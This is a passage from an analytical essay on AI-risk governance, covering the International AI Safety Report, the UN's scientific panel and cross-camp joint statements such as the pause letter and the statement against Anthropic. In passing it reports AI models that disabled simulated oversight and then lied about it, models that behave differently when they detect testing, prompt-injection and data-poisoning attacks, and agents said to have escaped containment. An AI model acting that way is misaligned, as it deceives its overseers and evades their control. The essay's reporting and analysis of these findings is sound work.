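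Both editions state as fact that existing models could not cause a loss of control, and treat its future likelihood as disputed. The second edition contains more evidence of worrying behaviour, including a laboratory study in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done.

Other changes help the sceptics. The report no longer presents experts who consider loss of control likely as a separate group. It also now includes two of the sceptics' reasons, that AI will never develop the necessary abilities and that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The new material on deployment fits the normal-technology view because it treats the danger as depending partly on what people let a model do. A model that can rent computers and move money has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks.

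The writers dropped two useful passages. One explained a mathematical argument that many people in the catastrophic-risk camp consider important: most goals are easier to achieve if nobody can interfere, so a capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to evade control. The 2025 report added that some of the key mathematical models wrongly assume an AI is equally likely to draw any of the possible lessons from its training. The other passage showed readers which evidence should change their minds. It said that nobody could rule out AI with the necessary abilities within several years if progress was extremely rapid, but that such AI was unlikely in that time otherwise.

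Neither section gives a probability or the number of experts who hold each view. The phrase "some experts" lets Hinton and Narayanan advise on the same text, but a minister who reads it cannot tell whether the sceptics are a handful of people or half the field.

### Can a yearly report keep up?

The first edition was out of date before it was published. Its writers finished on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI then announced test results for its o3 model. Bengio added a note saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, himself included, had thought out of reach. He told readers to bear in mind that AI had improved since the writers assessed the risks.

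In October 2025, Bengio conceded in the foreword to *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the first of two short updates, that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) covered new abilities and their risks in the update. They reported that some models could apparently tell when they were being tested and change their behaviour, but stressed that the evidence came mainly from laboratories. Four months later, the report's second edition said that models did this "regularly".

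The November update, also by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), was about safeguards. Attackers who planted hidden instructions in a model's input still succeeded about half the time when given ten attempts. An attacker could also corrupt a model by adding as few as 250 malicious documents to its training data. The advisory panel commented on both updates, so the writers kept international review while publishing faster.

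The second edition, from February 2026, covers evidence published before December 2025, including METR's time-horizon graph. It concluded that agents could not yet work alone for long enough to cause a loss of control. It also reported that models that tried to evade oversight in laboratory tests typically failed in basic ways or got caught. The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 and the critical incidents that OpenAI took months to discover or disclose were not losses of control in the report's sense, because people could still stop the models. But a government that relied on the February text in July would have been too confident that companies would notice such behaviour quickly.

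### Which risks belong in it?

The first edition had sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment and the gap between rich and poor countries in AI research. The second covered only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do, and acknowledged that this left out bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. Bengio explained that the writers had consulted widely and wanted to complement a new UN panel with a broader remit.

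This was a loss for the present-harms camp. The second edition still covers some harms that people already suffer, such as fake intimate images and unreliable advice, and it reports falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. But it includes these subjects because they are new or uncertain, a criterion that excludes discrimination by old, simple programs.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes a different criticism, from the field of system safety, which studies accidents as failures of whole organisations as well as machines. It praises the first edition for showing how hard it is to measure what AI can do, but objects that the writers looked mainly for technical ways to reduce risk. It adds that a reliable system is not necessarily safe. The second edition partly addresses this criticism. Its chapter on reducing risk is no longer called "Technical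 approaches to risk management", and it has a section on how society can withstand and recover from harm.

People in the catastrophic-risk camp, including the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, have reason to find it too mild. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), he said that AI agents had escaped containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks, and that the Council faced "an unprecedented threat". The speech differs from the February report partly because of what happened in between. The rest of the difference is probably deliberate, since the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the chair's views. If Bengio had written the report in the tone of the speech, Narayanan and Kapoor might well have refused to take part.

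### The United States declines to sign

The advisory panel for the first edition included Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce. In February 2026, Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department did not respond to a journalist's question about the decision.

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, came closest to giving an official reason later that month at the AI summit in New Delhi. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he said "We totally reject global governance of AI". He also complained that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy, but he did not mention the report.

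Dislike of the subject is a more plausible explanation than opposition to global governance. The administration wanted summits to discuss opportunities, so it had little reason to put its name to a long account of dangers. Opposition to global governance is a poor explanation because the report sets no rules and recommends no policy. The United States also endorsed the summit's voluntary declaration, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), so it was not refusing every international text on AI. It may not have objected to anything in particular, since it had also left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January.

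The refusal did little harm to the report's science. Researchers at American universities still helped write it, American companies reviewed it, and China, the EU and Britain remained on the panel. Under Bengio's rules, American officials could only leave, whereas the IPCC's rules would have let them hold up the summary or bargain over its wording.

The political damage is harder to measure. The report now has no official to promote its findings in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. But an American signature would not have obliged the administration to do anything. Its absence is also little evidence that the administration thought advanced models harmless, since four months later it forced Anthropic to withdraw two of them.

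### Summits, laws and companies

Bengio's team presented the interim version of the report at the Seoul summit, and published the first edition just before the Paris summit and the second just before the New Delhi summit. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes the report as the way the summits were meant to build knowledge and consensus about the risks of frontier AI.

Ministers have each found their own priorities in the report. In forewords to the second edition, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that a shared understanding would build trust and help people adopt AI, while India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, connected safety with inclusion and fair access to computing power. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources summarises the findings on an official page, *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). Governments evidently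 find the report worth presenting, but these examples do not show that they use it to make decisions.

There is much less evidence that the report has changed a law or a company's policy. Like the report, the EU's code of practice covers loss of control, but this may be only because Bengio worked on both. Most of the visible influence between the report and company policies runs from the companies to the report, which describes their safety frameworks and relies on their own tests for some of its evidence.

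### The UN's own panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It has 40 members, who serve three-year terms and publish a report every year, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. Its two chairs are Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out in July 2026, just before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance. It covers seven areas, including human rights, child safety, the economy and the environment, so it can cover much of what Bengio's other team left out of the International AI Safety Report. The two reports share a central idea, which is that policymakers need evidence before they act, but it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear.

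The panel still covers catastrophic risk despite its broader scope. Its main warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. At the launch, Bengio said that science could not rule out catastrophic harm from more capable AI, while Ressa warned that humanity was on course to miss the technology's benefits, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

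The UN panel has been more divisive than the *International AI Safety Report*, partly because governments had to vote on it. They appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained, saying that Russia's nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

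Britain's delegate urged the new members to agree on how they would handle differences of opinion and to publish the rules. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had already suggested letting experts add notes of dissent. It also suggested letting an advisory council change a report's wording by a two-thirds majority, in the hope of giving governments more of a stake in the report. Unlike at the IPCC, a single country could not hold up the text under that rule, but a large enough group of countries could remove a finding they disliked.

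## Joint statements signed across camps

The *International AI Safety Report* is a long account of the evidence, agreed on by its contributors, that leaves policy to others. People on opposing sides of the AI dispute have also signed short public statements, which take a position but usually require nothing more of signatories. In this they differ from the other artifacts, since Star held that boundary objects arise from work that groups have to do together.

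| Statement | Length | Demand | Signatories | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | About 600 words | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810, including Bengio, Musk and the psychologist Gary Marcus | No leading lab paused |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | 22 words | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Hundreds at first, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Britain's prime minister took notice |
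| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | 30 words | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | 134,015 | No prohibition in the United States |
| Statement on Anthropic, November 2026 | 69 words | Reject Anthropic's attempt to "amass power" | Over 1,000 in six days | Anthropic's share sale went ahead |

### The pause letter and its critics

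The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks, organised the pause letter about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for a government moratorium if the labs refused. It proposed that labs and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety protocols. None of the other three statements proposed a joint task.

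The institute had some reason to think the letter was neutral. Its signatories warned about propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, and they asked for watermarks on AI-generated media and liability for harm. The reference list included both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the harms of large language models.

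Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied to the letter within days. They agreed with some of its recommendations, including watermarking, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In their view, the real harms were already happening and resulted from decisions by people and companies. They listed worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They also blamed the letter's priorities on longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to people in the far future.

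They had good reason to object to how the letter cited their work. It cited "Stochastic Parrots" to support a sentence about the risks of AI with "human-competitive intelligence". The paper argued that language models produce fluent text without understanding it, so readers who knew the paper would have seen the letter as assuming what its critics disputed.

The two sides also judged the scope of the pause differently. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not stop AI research in general or affect systems already on the market. This made it a moderate request to people worried about future models, but to people worried about existing products, it exempted everything that was already hurting people.

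Yudkowsky didn't sign the letter because he thought a six-month pause was far too short. Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that speculative dangers were distracting people from real ones.

### One sentence on extinction

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a much shorter text. David Krueger, then a researcher at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because more people could agree on it than on a letter. The signatories declared that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

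The statement included no reasons and no remedy. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei could therefore sign alongside Hinton and Bengio without changing anything their companies did. The organisers only wanted to make it easier for experts to speak openly about extreme risks, so the list of signatories was itself a result.

The sentence still favoured one camp, because extinction was the only danger from AI that it named. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, replied that bias and misinformation were urgent too and that societies could manage several risks at once. This is true in principle, but it doesn't answer the worry that money and attention are limited. Gebru also distrusted warnings from people who had invested billions in AI companies. Émile Torres, a philosopher who often writes with Gebru, also argued against the statement.

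### A prohibition with two conditions

The October 2025 statement, also organised by the Future of Life Institute, had an unusual political mix of signatories, including Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. It called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and "strong public buy-in". Signatories did not have to agree on how to measure either condition. Those who thought superintelligence could never be safe could expect a permanent ban, while more hopeful signatories could expect a delay.

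The heads of the largest American labs had been willing to call reducing the risk of extinction a priority, but they did not endorse a ban on developing superintelligence, their own companies' goal. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counts six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI among the signatories, but none of those companies' leaders. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), was the only leader to sign from the eight developers it lists.

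### How accelerationists and safety researchers signed one text

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself, which the company warns about, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its promises. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company".

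Amodei had signed the same center's statement in 2023, and now the center was targeting his company. The signatories included Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and several leaders of PauseAI. Guillaume Verdon, who helped found effective accelerationism, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, and Rumman Chowdhury, who is known for auditing AI systems for bias, also signed. So did Torres, who had opposed the extinction statement. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) quotes Hendrycks as saying that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" but recognise the danger of a company convinced that its own dominance is good for everyone.

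The statement's wording helps explain how the signatories could all sign. It mentions the fear that AI might escape human control only as something Anthropic warns about, so an accelerationist who thinks the fear is absurd can still call Anthropic a hypocrite for racing ahead.

The charge that Anthropic lobbied for "self-serving regulation" also fits two opposite complaints. According to Constantin, the organisers meant that the company had lobbied to weaken safety bills. Accelerationists could read it as their usual complaint that safety rules protect large companies.

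Supporters of open models had a more recent grievance. In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict models that anyone can download. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, although Amodei insisted the company had never called for banning them. This may have mattered to Wolf, whose company hosts such models, but the link is an inference.

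The statement does not specify what Anthropic should do instead, and the signatories probably would not have agreed on an alternative. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, calls on Anthropic to immediately stop pursuing self-improving AI and to push for laws requiring its competitors to stop too. Accelerationists generally oppose such laws. The institute also quotes a line about curbing Anthropic's "political influence" that is not in the published statement and may come from an earlier draft.

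Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused Anthropic of warning the public about extinction while telling investors that self-improving AI was a competitive advantage. Soares was less certain that the company was wrong to build dangerous technology if it could do so more safely than others. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he argued that a company that takes on this responsibility must also do everything it can to change the conditions that make it race.

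People concerned with present harms could reach the same verdict for another reason. When Anthropic changed its safety policy, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued that the company had always focused on future catastrophes and neglected harm from current models. Her objection would still apply if Anthropic gave up self-improving AI altogether.

Anthropic had answered similar criticism in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can have better safeguards than its competitors and still speed up a dangerous race. Anthropic had already defended staying in the race when it rewrote that policy in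 February.

The signatories wrote that Anthropic had "quietly" weakened its pledges. Anthropic did weaken them by dropping its implied promise to pause, but "quietly" was wrong for at least that change, which the company announced and explained at length.

Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, reported about 430 signatures by the evening of 19 November. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, reported that the organisers had counted more than 1,000 by 24 November. The signatures did not visibly deter investors, and Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion in the largest initial share sale ever.

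### What two rival forecasts have in common

In November 2025, the magazine *Asterisk* published "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology", an essay that Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with several of the *AI 2027* forecasters. Some of their points of agreement depend on "strong AGI", roughly an AI that can do almost any mental work at least as well as people.

| Point of agreement | What it concerns |
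|---|---|
| Nobody has solved alignment | The present |
| AI should not make important decisions or control critical systems | The present |
| Transparency, audits and incident reports are useful, and governments need to be better able to follow the industry | The present |
| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | The present |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet, and most existing benchmarks will soon be too easy | A forecast |
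| AI may keep failing at some everyday tasks, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade | A forecast |
| AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives | Conditional on strong AGI not yet existing |
| Strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon | Conditional on its early arrival |
| A secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself out of public view, would be bad | Conditional on one happening, though governments should watch for it now |

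The conditional points work much like a company's capability threshold because neither side has to concede anything about whether strong AGI is near. The points about the present are more useful to legislators because they support measures that both sides want now, such as incident reporting.

The agreement on secret intelligence explosions may be the first to come under strain. Readers of METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic, published a year after the essay, might disagree about whether it shows the beginning of such an explosion or faster progress that an outside evaluator managed to inspect. The essay includes no test that would settle the question.

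### Did the signatories work together?

Of the joint statements, the extinction statement is the most likely to have led to government action. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared it and wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully". About a week later, he announced the summit that led to the *International AI Safety Report*. But Sunak had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei before the statement appeared, so he might well have held the summit without it.

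The pause letter proposed shared work that never began because no leading lab stopped training. One signatory, the investor Ian Hogarth, later chaired the British taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. He worked there with the labs he had asked to pause, but the government had created the taskforce for its own reasons.

The superintelligence statement has at least one documented later use. The Future of Life Institute treats companies' endorsement of it as an indicator when judging the labs, which draws on the list of names and requires no work from the signatories.

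It is too early to judge the statement on Anthropic by its results. Amodei announced a delay in training 12 days after the statement appeared, but there is no evidence that it caused the delay. Two signatories, Phil Aroneanu and Sarah Gardner, founded or co-founded groups that sued Anthropic and four other companies that month. The lawsuit is joint action, but the groups had probably begun preparing it before the statement appeared.

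Writing the joint essay required more collaboration than signing any of the four statements. Opponents had to agree on the essay's wording, whereas most signatories only had to approve a finished text. Even so, the essay did not create an institution or a law.

A less famous letter came closer to joint work on legislation. In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice (later Encode) published an open letter calling for three specific US policies to address both present and future harms. Encode then co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53. The letter may not have caused this, but Encode had staff who could keep working on a bill after the signatures were collected.
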